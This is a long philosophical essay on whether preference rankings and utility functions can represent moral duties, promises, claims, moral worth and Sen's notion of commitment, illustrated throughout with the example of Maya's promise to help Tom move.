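Joyce's rule for complete descriptions is more permissive than Broome's principle because it includes any circumstance that would change the person's preference, whether or not it should. Broome uses his stricter principle to argue against the moderate Humean view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If he is right, we can't tell whether preferences are coherent until we have judged which of them are reasonable.

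A Humean can answer that decision theory starts from a description that already includes whatever matters to the agent, and sets no standard for what should matter. Transitivity still constrains Maurice on this view, because if he doesn't care about cowardice, he can't appeal to it to show that his preferences aren't circular. This is a persuasive defence of decision theory, but it also means that nothing in the theory requires a modeller to include broken promises in Maya's outcomes. The modeller can include them if she cares about them. Otherwise, his only reason to include them is that he already thinks she has a duty to keep her word.

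### Theories that no single ranking reproduces

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, looks for theories that the recipe cannot make consequentialist, even under a generous definition of consequentialism. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked available world. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

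Constraints violate agent neutrality, the condition that any two people facing the same options have the same duties. Maya and Tom, for example, might each have to choose between two worlds. In the first, Maya keeps her promise and Tom breaks his. In the second, Tom keeps his promise and Maya breaks hers. Maya ought to choose the first world, and Tom ought to choose the second. No single ranking of the two worlds reproduces both choices.

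Consequentializers can answer that everybody should promote the same thing, keeping one's own promises, just as two runners both aim to win the race. Brown represents this idea by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person in it. He then proves that if one such ranking reproduces a theory's verdicts, many others do too. This is because nobody ever chooses between being Maya in one world and being Tom in another, so we can change how those two pairs compare without affecting anyone's duties. He concludes that under such theories there is no single thing, the good, that everyone should maximize.

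This is a problem for a consequentialist who thinks outcomes have a single value that is the same for everyone. It matters much less to someone who models preferences, since he already gives each person a separate utility function and doesn't expect utilities to be comparable between people. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disputes Brown's conclusion even for consequentialists. He argues that constraints are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone, if we distinguish outcomes partly by how they appear to the person acting.

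Brown's condition about dilemmas requires that every choice include at least one permissible option. Suppose Maya has promised the same hour to both Tom and her sister, and that breaking a promise is always wrong. Whatever she does is then wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, which the model counts as right. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so nobody needs to reproduce them. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which every option has something above it. Every option then counts as wrong, as the dilemma requires, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen argues that there are at least five ways to construct a consequentialist theory that matches a theory with dilemmas.

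Dominance concerns pairs of options. If one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the wrong one can't become right in a different choice where the right one is still available. Brown's clearest counterexample is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative:

| Option | Well-being | Choice among A, B and C | Choice among A, B and D |
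|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | right | right |
| B | 80 | wrong | right |
| C | 120 | right | not available |
| D | 60 | not available | wrong |

When C is available, an act must produce at least 96, so B is wrong. When D replaces C, 80 is enough. A ranking must therefore put A above B to fit the first choice, but level with B to fit the second. As with the polite guest, the verdict depends on which other options are available. A modeller could include the available options in the description of each outcome, but Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the theory equally well.

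Theories that let people sacrifice their own interests also violate dominance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself relieves more pain, but giving it to the stranger also seems permissible. Theodore Sider's theory allows either choice by using two rankings, one by everyone's well-being and one by the well-being of everyone except you. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. The encyclopedia counts this as a successful case of consequentializing, but Brown counts it as a failure because no single ranking yields the theory's verdicts in every choice.

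Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, since a view that could match every theory would have no content of its own. The limits also matter less for duties like Maya's than they seem to. A ranking specific to her and to the time can reproduce a constraint against breaking promises, as long as some option is always permissible. It does worse with permissions, because when one option ranks highest, it is the only one she may choose.

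Some consequentializers accept a ranking that matches our duties less closely so that the ranking itself is more believable. Portmore holds that one outcome should rank above another only if the person acting ought to prefer it. Suppose a theory requires a mother to report her daughter to the police, but we think she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. On Portmore's approach, the theory's requirement and our judgement about her preference can't both be right, so we have to revise one.

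### Duties that a person might be breaking

People often don't know whether an act would break a duty. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory of duties largely for this reason. Once a utility function represents the duties, he can use expected utility to work out what the theory requires when the facts are uncertain.

Ranking outcomes works badly for absolute duties. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything a person does has some chance of breaking a promise she has forgotten. If a breach is worth minus infinity, any chance of one makes an act's expected utility minus infinity. A one-in-a-million chance then counts as much as a certainty, and if every option carries some chance of a breach, the model can't rank them.

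Lexical priority at least distinguishes larger risks from smaller ones. Suppose that Maya wants to spend a free Sunday walking by the sea, which is worth 5, and there is one chance in a million that she promised to be somewhere else. She could instead spend the day ringing everyone she knows to check. That would be worth −20 but would halve the chance of a breach. We compare the probability of a breach first:

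- Walking: probability 0.000001, other value 5.
- Ringing round: probability 0.0000005, other value −20.

Ringing round ranks above the walk, and would still do so if the walk were worth a million. An absolutist could reply that the duty applies only when a breach is certain, but then it would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

The natural compromise is a threshold, on which an act is absolutely wrong if the probability of a breach is above, say, 10%, but a large enough benefit can justify it below that level. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises a deeper problem. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. You accept a theory that tells you to kill deliberate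 attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing innocent people. You don't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose that each has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

For each skier, the probability of innocence is below the threshold, so you may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%, which is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both. An absolutist could insist on judging each shot separately, but this would imply that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both, which is hard to believe.

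Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that the threshold applies to each potential victim. Neither skier runs more than a 10% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports two objections. The original problem returns if several acts put the same person at risk. The proposal also favours exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it. If a hundred people each run an independent 9% risk, at least one will almost certainly be wrongly killed.

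Criminal courts face this problem on a large scale. Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If a court convicts only when it is 99% sure of guilt, and its estimates are accurate, about ten of every thousand people it convicts will be innocent. Huemer argues that Anscombe's principle may therefore forbid any workable system of punishment.

An absolutist might try to avoid the problem by forbidding only intentional harm, since people seem to know their own intentions. Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, and that even if they knew their intentions perfectly, they could still be unsure whether the person they meant to harm was innocent. The shooter on the mountain, for example, has no doubt that he intends to kill the skiers, but he is unsure whether they are innocent.

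Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Chad Lee-Stronach combines this rule with lexical priority, and Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give adequate guidance if they disregard tiny chances of breaching a duty. Maya could then go for her walk. But someone who ignores a one-in-ten-thousand risk on ten thousand separate occasions has about a 63% chance of breaching the duty at least once.

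Finite weights avoid these difficulties because a large enough benefit can outweigh any duty. If a breach has a weight of −8, a one-in-a-million chance of one subtracts only 0.000008 from the value of Maya's walk, so she goes, but she also abandons Tom for a concert worth 15. Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and also D. Black, keep the weight finite but put an upper limit on the value of everything else, so that no benefit can justify a certain breach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of killing of up to 10%.

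This is the most promising way to fit absolute duties into an ordinary utility function, but the limit has odd effects. In the skier case, each shot has an expected disvalue of 0.08 × 1,000 = 80. Two shots have an expected disvalue of 160, which is more than saving any number of lives can be worth. If you consider the shots together, the model never permits both, even if each avalanche would kill a million people. The limit also leads to extreme caution once a lot of good is assured. If saving a thousand people is already worth 99, the model ranks saving them for certain above a 98% chance of saving a billion.

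Some philosophers doubt that any version of expected utility theory can represent duties under risk. If Maya drives to Tom's much too fast and luckily hits nobody, the theory treats the outcome as equal to one in which she drove carefully, all else being equal. Yet many people would say that she wronged the pedestrians she endangered. A modeller could redescribe the outcome as "nobody hurt, after a serious risk", but its value would then depend on how probable an accident had been. The theory requires the value of an outcome to be independent of its probability and of what else might have happened.

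Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He does not assign a utility to each outcome. On his view, Maya may drive to Tom's at a normal speed because the pedestrians she passes also benefit from living in a town where people can drive. She is not permitted to speed, because a system that let everyone speed would leave the pedestrians worse off.

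## Whether matching the right choices is enough

Suppose a modeller solves all these problems and finds a ranking that puts the required act first in every choice Maya could face. The ranking might still not explain why she ought to help Tom. It might also fail to show that she owes her help to Tom in particular, or whether she deserves credit for giving it. Some defenders of preference models think a more detailed ranking can cover these things, and others think a model of choice doesn't need to.

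### Which properties matter and how they weigh

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a formal account of what a ranking of options leaves out. They begin with a moral theory's verdicts, which specify the permissible options in each situation. They then represent the theory itself by two further things: the properties that matter in each situation, and a weighing relation, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K, the verdicts follow from one rule:

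x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every available option y.

For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts outweigh smaller ones. For someone who wants to minimize rights violations, the relevant properties are the violations, and a smaller set outweighs a larger one.

Suppose Maya's neighbour Nell also helps Tom whenever he asks. They have both helped him three times. Each time, both had promised, he could not have managed without them, and they gave up something they would have enjoyed. But different properties matter to them:

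| | Maya | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | keeping promises, enjoyment | meeting needs, enjoyment |
| What outweighs what | a kept promise outweighs enjoyment | a met need outweighs enjoyment |
| Relevant property of helping Tom | keeps a promise | meets a need |
| Relevant property of the alternative | enjoyable | enjoyable |
| Choice | help Tom | help Tom |

A ranking with "help Tom" above the alternative fits both women and contains neither the promise nor the need.

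Maya and Nell would choose differently if Tom needed help that nobody had promised him. But two different theories can also lead to the same choices in every possible situation. Suppose Maya comes to think that promises and needs both matter. Nell still thinks that only needs matter, but she now holds that anyone who has received a promise needs it to be kept. If she gives this need the same weight that Maya gives to promises, the two will always agree about what to do, but they will still disagree about whether a promise matters in itself.

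Dietrich and List compare this to a problem W. V. Quine raised about science, that two theories can fit all the same observations. Some philosophers of science think nothing important then depends on which theory we choose, while others think at most one of them is true. James Dreier takes something like the first view of moral theories with the same verdicts. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who thinks reasons are important should take the second.

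Harsanyi and Kant, for example, both think Maya should keep her promise, but Harsanyi's reason is that people are better off on average under a rule that makes promises binding. The same difficulty arises in testing the moral views of language models. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) criticizes a set of test questions called ETHICS, which is meant partly to measure how well a model understands deontology, the view that morality consists of duties. A utilitarian who chooses rules by their consequences could pass, because the questions test whether the model can follow certain rules and don't test how the rules should be selected.

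Defenders of preference models can point out that the weighing relation is itself a ranking, of sets of properties rather than options. If it is complete and transitive, a utility function over those sets can usually represent it, and so record that promises matter to Maya and needs matter to Nell. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks formal models cannot represent reasons, but defenders who give it concede that a ranking of options alone is not enough.

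### The charge of empty redescription

Critics say that the recipe for consequentializing merely restates a theory of duties. Dietrich and List show how this can happen. If a modeller builds the whole situation into the description of each option, no option occurs in more than one situation. He can then rank the permissible options in each situation above the impermissible ones, whatever the theory. The ranking is always consistent, but it is only a cumbersome list of the verdicts he started with.

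Their own method can become empty in the same way. If the modeller counts "being this option in this situation" as a property that could matter, he can represent any set of verdicts by stipulating that the properties of the permissible options outweigh the others. As with utility functions, he first has to decide which properties could be reasons.

Critics also object that consequentializing reverses the order of explanation. Suppose Maya asks why she mustn't go to the concert, and the modeller answers that going has a lower-ranked outcome. If she asks why it ranks lower, he has to say that it includes a broken promise and that she ought not to break promises. He used her duty to construct the ranking, so the ranking can't explain the duty.

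*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes the related point that being a reason is a relation between a fact and an act. "Permissible", by contrast, describes an act, and "better than" compares two acts. The fact that Maya promised counts in favour of helping Tom, and we can say so without mentioning the concert. Her preference for helping Tom over the concert only compares the two options, so it doesn't represent the promise.

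Douglas Portmore, who defends consequentializing, accepts that two theories can give the same verdicts and still be different theories. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he writes that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". He therefore offers the consequentialist version as a rival explanation of what makes acts right. It preserves the idea, which many people find compelling, that it is always permissible to do what is best. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he also objects to textbooks that treat the two views as mutually exclusive.

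Portmore can answer the complaint about circularity because he ranks outcomes by what the person acting ought to prefer, rather than copying the ranking from her duties. On his view, Maya's promise gives her a reason to prefer the outcome in which she keeps it, and this explains why she ought to help. The account needn't be circular, because one explanation can rest on another. But it works only if her reason to prefer that outcome doesn't depend on her duty to help. If she ought to prefer it *because* she owes Tom her help, then her duty explains what she ought to prefer, as the critics say.

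The existence of a matching ranking does not settle which explanation is right. Philosophers have also discussed rewriting theories in the opposite direction, as theories of duty, which they call "Kantianizing" or "deontologizing". If the same verdicts fit several formats, the mere existence of a ranking gives someone who already accepts a theory of duties no reason to switch to it. An economist who only wants to predict what Maya will do can ignore this dispute, as long as his ranking does more than list her past choices.

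### What Maya owes to Tom

If Tom tells Maya on Friday that she needn't come, she is free to go to the concert. Her sister can't free her by saying the same thing, and Maya can't free herself by deciding that the promise no longer matters to her. Philosophers say that Maya owes her help *to* Tom and that he has a claim on her. If she lets him down, she wrongs him. He can complain, she owes him an apology, and only he can forgive her for it.

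A ranking can reproduce the effects of Tom releasing Maya from her promise. With the earlier numbers, going to the concert and breaking her promise is worth 2 to Maya, less than the 6 for helping Tom. After he releases her, going breaks no promise, so the concert is worth the full 10 and she goes. The modeller has to include Tom's words in the description of the outcome and make sure her sister's words do not have the same effect.

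He cannot work out who has this power by looking at who benefits. Suppose Maya had promised Tom to drive his mother to her new flat. His mother would benefit most, but Maya made the promise to Tom, so he has the claim. H. L. A. Hart made this point in the 1950s with the example of a promise to look after someone's aged mother. Tom can also release Maya when doing so leaves him worse off, and she can wrong him by breaking a promise even if he ends up better off.

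Dietrich and List's method comes closer to representing a claim. In one of their examples, the relevant properties have the form "the entitlement of individual *i* is satisfied", and what people are entitled to depends on the situation. A modeller could say that Maya's promise entitles Tom to her help and that the entitlement ends when he releases her. This specifies whose entitlement it is but not who can end it, so the modeller would also need a rule that only the person who received a promise can give up the entitlement it creates.

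With that rule, the model represents much of what it means to owe something to someone. But the rule is about people and their powers, and the ranking only follows from it. A ranking without the rule predicts what Maya does after a release, but it treats Tom's permission like any other fact that stops a breach from counting against an option. The digital assistant makes this kind of mistake when it accepts the ticket after Maya says she would rather hear the concert, because it in effect lets her release herself.

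Even the fuller model can go wrong if it treats claims as interchangeable. Under the theory in Dietrich and List's example, a planner should satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible. If the same rule applied to promises, Maya would have to break her promise to Tom whenever that let her keep two promises to other people. Tom could fairly object that keeping her promises to others doesn't settle what she owes him.

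### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Michael Stocker's *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976) argues that something is missing when people act only on the reasons that moral theories give them. In his example, a patient recovering from a long illness thanks a friend for visiting. The friend replies that he came because he thought it was his duty, and he means it literally. Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks not just that she is his wife but also that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has, Williams said, "one thought too many".

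In both cases the man makes the right choice, and a ranking of his options contains nothing to criticize. Philosophers who write about *moral worth* ask what more a right act needs before the person deserves credit for it. They agree that she must not have done the right thing by accident, and that Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business, deserves no credit for being fair.

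Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that the shopkeeper would be acting well by accident even if the pursuit of profit always led to right acts, so the problem is not that his motive is unreliable. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. On her view, a person deserves praise for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right, so Maya deserves praise if she comes because she promised, whether or not she also thinks "this is my duty".

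Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is stealing Jim from his owner and therefore wrong. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't do it because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself. He responds to what makes helping right without knowing that it is right, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise.

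Arpaly also describes the opposite case. Ron wants to kill Tamara but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He believes that killing a fellow Jew is wrong but that killing in general is not, and Tamara is Jewish. He does what is right because he thinks it is right, but his reason is bad, and Arpaly gives him no credit.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a similar view, that an act has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that justify it. She argues that this view has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts that against utilitarianism. If she is right, thinking about motives can help us decide which acts are right.

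Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King defend views closer to Kant's. Sliwa requires that a person both care about doing what is right and know that her act is right. This can exclude Ron, because someone who reaches a true conclusion from such a false principle doesn't seem to know it. In *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018), Johnson King requires only that the person tried to do the right thing and succeeded. She argues that people do the right thing by accident if they have no idea that it is right. Huck has no idea that helping Jim is right, so on her view his act lacks moral worth.

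Johnson King illustrates such accidents with someone who promises to attend a friend's gig at a coffee shop and then forgets. She goes there at the right time anyway, because she wants coffee and the shop gives 80% of its profits to charity. Her motive is good, but she keeps her promise only by luck. Arpaly can agree, since the donations aren't what made going obligatory. The case shows that a good motive isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether Huck deserves credit.

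Johnson King also answers the complaint that it is cold to be moved by rightness itself. If an act is right because it is fair, something else makes it fair, perhaps the fact that it gives resources to those who need them most. Someone who cares about fairness can be just as mistaken about what is fair as someone who cares about rightness can be about what is right, so Johnson King sees no reason to praise a concern for fairness and disparage a concern for rightness. This is a good answer to the charge that a concern for rightness is especially likely to go wrong, but it is less successful against Stocker, because the patient wanted his friend to come for *his* sake, and a visitor moved by fairness would disappoint him too.

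Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, think that both kinds of motive count. They argue that a person's attitude to the wrongness of her act and her attitude to the features that make it wrong can each affect how much she is to blame. They infer that the same is true of praise. The inference depends on praise and blame working alike, which they defend at length. Their view would explain why neither side has persuaded the other with its favourite cases.

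These philosophers disagree about which motive earns credit, but none thinks that making the right choice is enough to earn it. Defenders of preference models can again appeal to hypothetical choices, since the shopkeeper would start to overcharge children without market pressure to charge fairly. Fearnley argues that philosophers who share Arpaly's view should consider such cases too.

Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, identifies a difficulty for all sides of this debate. An act is non-accidentally right only if the person would also have acted rightly in at least some other circumstances. But it seems that what she would have done in other circumstances shouldn't determine how much credit she deserves for what she did. Isserow concludes that we have to rethink which kind of accident matters for moral worth. If moral worth does consist in a pattern of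 actual and hypothetical choices, a sufficiently detailed preference model could represent it.

### Whether a preference can be a belief about what is good

Some philosophers think that Maya can come to want to help Tom just by judging that she ought to. If so, the simplest way to include moral judgement in a preference model would be to equate the strength of her desire with her degree of belief that helping is good. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that this equation leads to a contradiction except in trivial cases. Bradley and List restate his argument in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009).

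A is the proposition that Maya helps Tom, and A° is the proposition that it is good for her to help him. U measures desire and P measures degree of belief. U_A and P_A are their values after she learns that A is true.

1. Desire as belief: U(A) = P(A°).
2. Invariance: U_A(A) = U(A). Learning that she will help Tom does not change how much she wants to help him.
3. The first equation must also hold after she learns A. Her degree of belief in A° is then P(A° | A), the probability of A° given A, so U_A(A) = P(A° | A).
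4. It follows that P(A° | A) = P(A°). Whether she helps and whether helping is good must be independent of each other.

Maya's beliefs may satisfy this condition at first. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she will help and 80% likely that helping is good, and treats the two as independent. She then learns only that it won't turn out *both* that she helped and that helping was good:

| Possibility | Before | After |
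|---|---|---|
| She helps, and helping is good | 0.4 | 0 |
| She helps, and helping is not good | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| She doesn't help, and helping is good | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| She doesn't help, and helping is not good | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Her degree of belief that helping is good is now 0.67, so by the first equation the strength of her desire is also 0.67. If she then learned that she will help, her degree of belief would fall to 0, and her desire would have to fall with it. But Invariance does not allow her desire to change.

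Huw Price replied that the first equation should use a conditional probability: U(A) = P(A° | A). Maya should ask how likely helping is to be good, assuming she helps. After the news in the table, the answer is 0, and it stays 0 if she learns that she will help, so the contradiction disappears. Price's equation does not by itself refute Humeans, who could accept it and say that by "good" Maya means whatever fits the desires she started with.

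In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) find another way out, which they call the indexicality loophole. "Now" refers to one time today and another tomorrow. If what counts as good likewise depends partly on a person's state of mind, A° may be one proposition before Maya receives some news and another afterwards. The argument would then be unjustified in equating her degrees of belief before and after the news, because they would be beliefs in different propositions.

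Bradley and List separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. Suppose Maya's beliefs about the two are independent and she receives news only about what happens. If she hears that the road to Tom's flat is open, she may think she is more likely to help, but she will not think promises matter more than she did before. Under these restrictions, the equations are consistent. The news in the table does not meet these restrictions because it concerns both what happens and what is good.

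If the two kinds of belief are connected, Bradley and List think we should give up invariance. Suppose Maya trusts her own judgement, so that learning that she will help is evidence that helping is good. It would then be no surprise if she wanted to help more after learning this. They conclude that three claims can't all be true, but that nobody would plausibly hold all of them:

- Desire always equals the degree of belief that something is good.
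- Learning that something is true never changes the desire for it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes connected with whether it is good.

Humeans can reject the first claim, and their opponents can reject the second or the third.

A simpler defect of desire as belief is that it ignores *how* good things are. Suppose Maya is 90% sure that helping Tom would do 2 units of good and 40% sure that going to the hospital with her sister would do 10, and that each would otherwise do none. The equation sets her desire to help Tom at 0.9 and her desire to go with her sister at 0.4, so she should prefer to help Tom. But the expected good is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from helping Tom and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from going with her sister. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that desire should equal expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. *Desire, expectation, and invariance*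 adds that Lewis's invariance condition conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he used. The paper drops the condition and still refutes every version of desire as belief with only two levels of goodness.

Lewis's result therefore counts against the simplest equation but leaves open whether moral judgements can produce preferences. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept his equation. The equation relates the strength of Maya's desire to her beliefs about goodness, but it doesn't settle whether she wants to help because she thinks helping is good or calls helping good because she wants to do it.

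### From past choices to new cases

What a ranking leaves out has practical consequences when someone has to predict or advise on choices that nobody has observed. Suppose a modeller watches a woman who might be like Maya, who originally cared only about promises, or like Nell, who originally cared only about needs. Every time he has seen her help Tom, she had promised and he needed her. She may now face other situations:

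| Situation | If she is like Maya | If she is like Nell |
|---|---|---|
| She promised, and Tom needs help | helps | helps |
| She promised, but Tom's brother has brought a bigger van and three friends | helps | goes to the concert |
| She didn't promise, but Tom has sprained his wrist | goes to the concert | helps |

Suppose that each woman helps with probability 0.9 when the thing she cares about is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and that the modeller initially thinks the two types equally likely. Three observations of the first kind don't change his probabilities for the two types, and more of them wouldn't either, because both types would help equally often. He would put the chance that she helps Tom with his sprained wrist at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

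One observation of the second kind is more informative than all of those. If she turns up even though the brother is there, the probability that she is like Maya rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82, and the chance that she helps with the sprained wrist falls to about 0.33. But the modeller could learn this only because he had already considered that promises and needs might matter separately.

Developers who train chatbots on people's votes have the same problem when the features that raters care about always occur together. They can look for cases that separate the features, as the brother's arrival does, or ask people for their reasons. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) points out that analysts who advise clients on decisions also need reasons to explain their recommendations, and have trouble doing so with only beliefs and preferences. On one view of their job, the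 client should understand and accept the reasoning. A client who hears "because you promised" can reply that Tom released her from the promise yesterday.

However, people's own accounts of their reasons are not always reliable. If asked about his principles, Huck would say that it is wrong to help a slave escape. A modeller who relied on this answer would predict that Huck will turn in the next fugitive he meets. A modeller who thought Huck had been responding to Jim as a person would expect him to help again, at least once he had got to know the fugitive.

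## Whether people act against their preferences when they keep promises or help

Suppose Maya looks at the concert listing on Saturday morning, wishes she were going, and sets off for Tom's flat anyway. She seems to be acting against her preference, and the economist Amartya Sen defended that description. Hausman would say that she is acting on her preference, because her promise has already moved helping Tom to the top of her ranking. Sen's argument is partly about what moves people, which experiments can investigate. Economists have tried to separate the possible motives by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

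### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) begins with F. Y. Edgeworth's 1881 claim that the first principle of economics is that only self-interest moves people. Edgeworth did not believe this of the people around him, and called the typical man of his century "for the most part an impure egoist". Sen asks why economists kept an assumption that even Edgeworth thought unrealistic.

Sen argues that one way economists can protect the assumption that people are self-interested is to define preference by choice, as Samuelson proposed. Anyone whose choices are consistent then maximizes her own utility whatever she does. Sen points out that this is as true of "a raving altruist" as of a single-minded egoist, so we can't tell whether someone is selfish from the fact that she maximizes her utility in this sense.

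Sen therefore distinguishes two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. With sympathy, another person's situation affects your own welfare, as when hearing about somebody's torture makes you ill. You show commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Sen calls action based on sympathy egoistic in one sense, because the person who helps also gains. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains that Sen counts an action as based on sympathy only if the person would not have done it without the prospect of feeling better. Maya can be fond of Tom and delighted to see his boxes in the van without having acted from sympathy in this technical sense. Sympathy can also be a feeling that leads to no action, as when she is glad to hear that someone else has helped him.

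Sen defines commitment in two ways. In the narrower sense, a person acts from commitment if she chooses an option that she believes will leave her worse off than another available one. Someone who takes a job that unexpectedly makes her miserable therefore hasn't shown commitment. Maya has shown commitment if she expects a sore back and an afternoon without music to leave her worse off.

The narrower definition excludes people whose duty is also what is best for them. Suppose Maya would feel so guilty at the concert that she would enjoy it less than carrying boxes. Helping is then better for her, but avoiding guilt may not be why she helps. Sen's broader definition counts her as committed if she would still have helped in at least one situation where helping was no longer best for her. For example, we could ask whether she would go to Tom's after taking a pill that prevented remorse. Sen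 admits that such questions can be hard to answer, even about oneself.

Peacock argues that, under the broader definition, whether a person acts from commitment depends on her reason for acting. A committed person may expect her choice to make her better off, worse off or neither, so commitment can't be identified by gains and losses. She is committed if she would act on her reason whatever effect she expected on her welfare. This is how Peacock understands Sen's claim that commitment involves "counter-preferential" choice.

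Economists can add sympathy to their models fairly easily, since they already allow one person's situation to affect another's welfare. Commitment is harder to add because it breaks the link between what a person chooses and what is best for her.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and when A says the small one, B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got that one. Sen observes that B would be right if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because A would then lose nothing by B's choice. A's anger suggests that he would have taken it for some other reason.

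Peacock's *Norms commitment* discusses an interpretation on which A is following a norm, and reports that Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the example shows commitment at all. A's anger is weak evidence of commitment, because A might have been happy for B to have the large apple and still have thought him rude for grabbing it. A might also have been lying about which apple he would have taken.

Sen thinks commitment rarely matters when people buy things for themselves, apart from cases like a boycott of South African avocados. He thinks it matters more for public goods, such as roads and street lighting, which many people can use at once. If a government charges people according to how much they say they would benefit, each person can save money by understating the benefit. Economists have designed schemes that put honesty in people's self-interest, but Sen doubts that people lie whenever lying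 is profitable.

Sen imagines a world in which people act only from self-interest. A man asks a stranger the way to the railway station. The stranger points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The man agrees, intending to open the envelope and check it for valuables. Pontin and Lemos da Silva (2025) translated Sen's essay into Portuguese as *Otários racionais*. They chose a word for "fools" that suggests someone deliberately unpleasant, because they thought the usual words made Sen's rational fool sound merely naive.

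In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd lists voting, conscientious work and care for the environment among Sen's other examples of commitment. She stresses that commitment need not be admirable, because people make sacrifices for groups whose causes are bad, and oppressed people may come to accept a subordinate place as natural or deserved.

### Acting on a goal that is not one's own

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen went further. He argued that commitment can separate a person's choices from her own goals as well as from her welfare. As Cudd explains, he divided the usual assumption of self-interest into three parts:

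- **Self-centred welfare:** a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- **Self-welfare goal:** her only goal is her own welfare.
- **Self-goal choice:** she always chooses so as to achieve her own goals, whatever they are.

Sympathy violates the first assumption. Maya violates the second if one of her goals is for Tom to have help, even if it leaves her worse off. Modern utility theory can accommodate both cases because it allows people to have any goals. The third assumption is more central to the theory, and Sen thinks that committed people can violate it too.

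Sen's argument draws on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players want only money. If each pursues that goal, both defect and get 1 dollar each with the payoffs used earlier. If both follow a rule of cooperating, they get 3 dollars each, which serves their original goal better. Hausman would say players who follow the rule have different preferences from players who don't. Sen says they may only be acting *as if* they had different preferences. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on Sen, Peacock notes that Sen refuses to explain such choices by ascribing a further goal to the agent.

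Philip Pettit finds this hard to understand. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), he accepts that people act from commitment and that economists have neglected it. He also accepts that commitments can change someone's goals, as when Maya's promise makes turning up one of her goals. But he thinks that to act intentionally is to pursue a goal in light of one's beliefs. On this view, Maya would not be acting intentionally if she carried boxes downstairs and no goal of hers explained it, not even the goal of keeping her word.

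Cudd presents this as a dilemma. If a commitment moves Maya from outside, she isn't exercising her own agency when she carries the boxes. If it moves her from within, it is one of her goals, so it has not replaced them.

Pettit responds by distinguishing felt desires from desires in a thinner sense. Maya may feel no urge to carry boxes and still desire to do so in this thinner sense, since she is disposed to find the means and use them. These thinner desires resemble those Nagel thought we can ascribe to anyone who acts intentionally. Pettit can therefore keep the standard theory without claiming that Maya feels like going.

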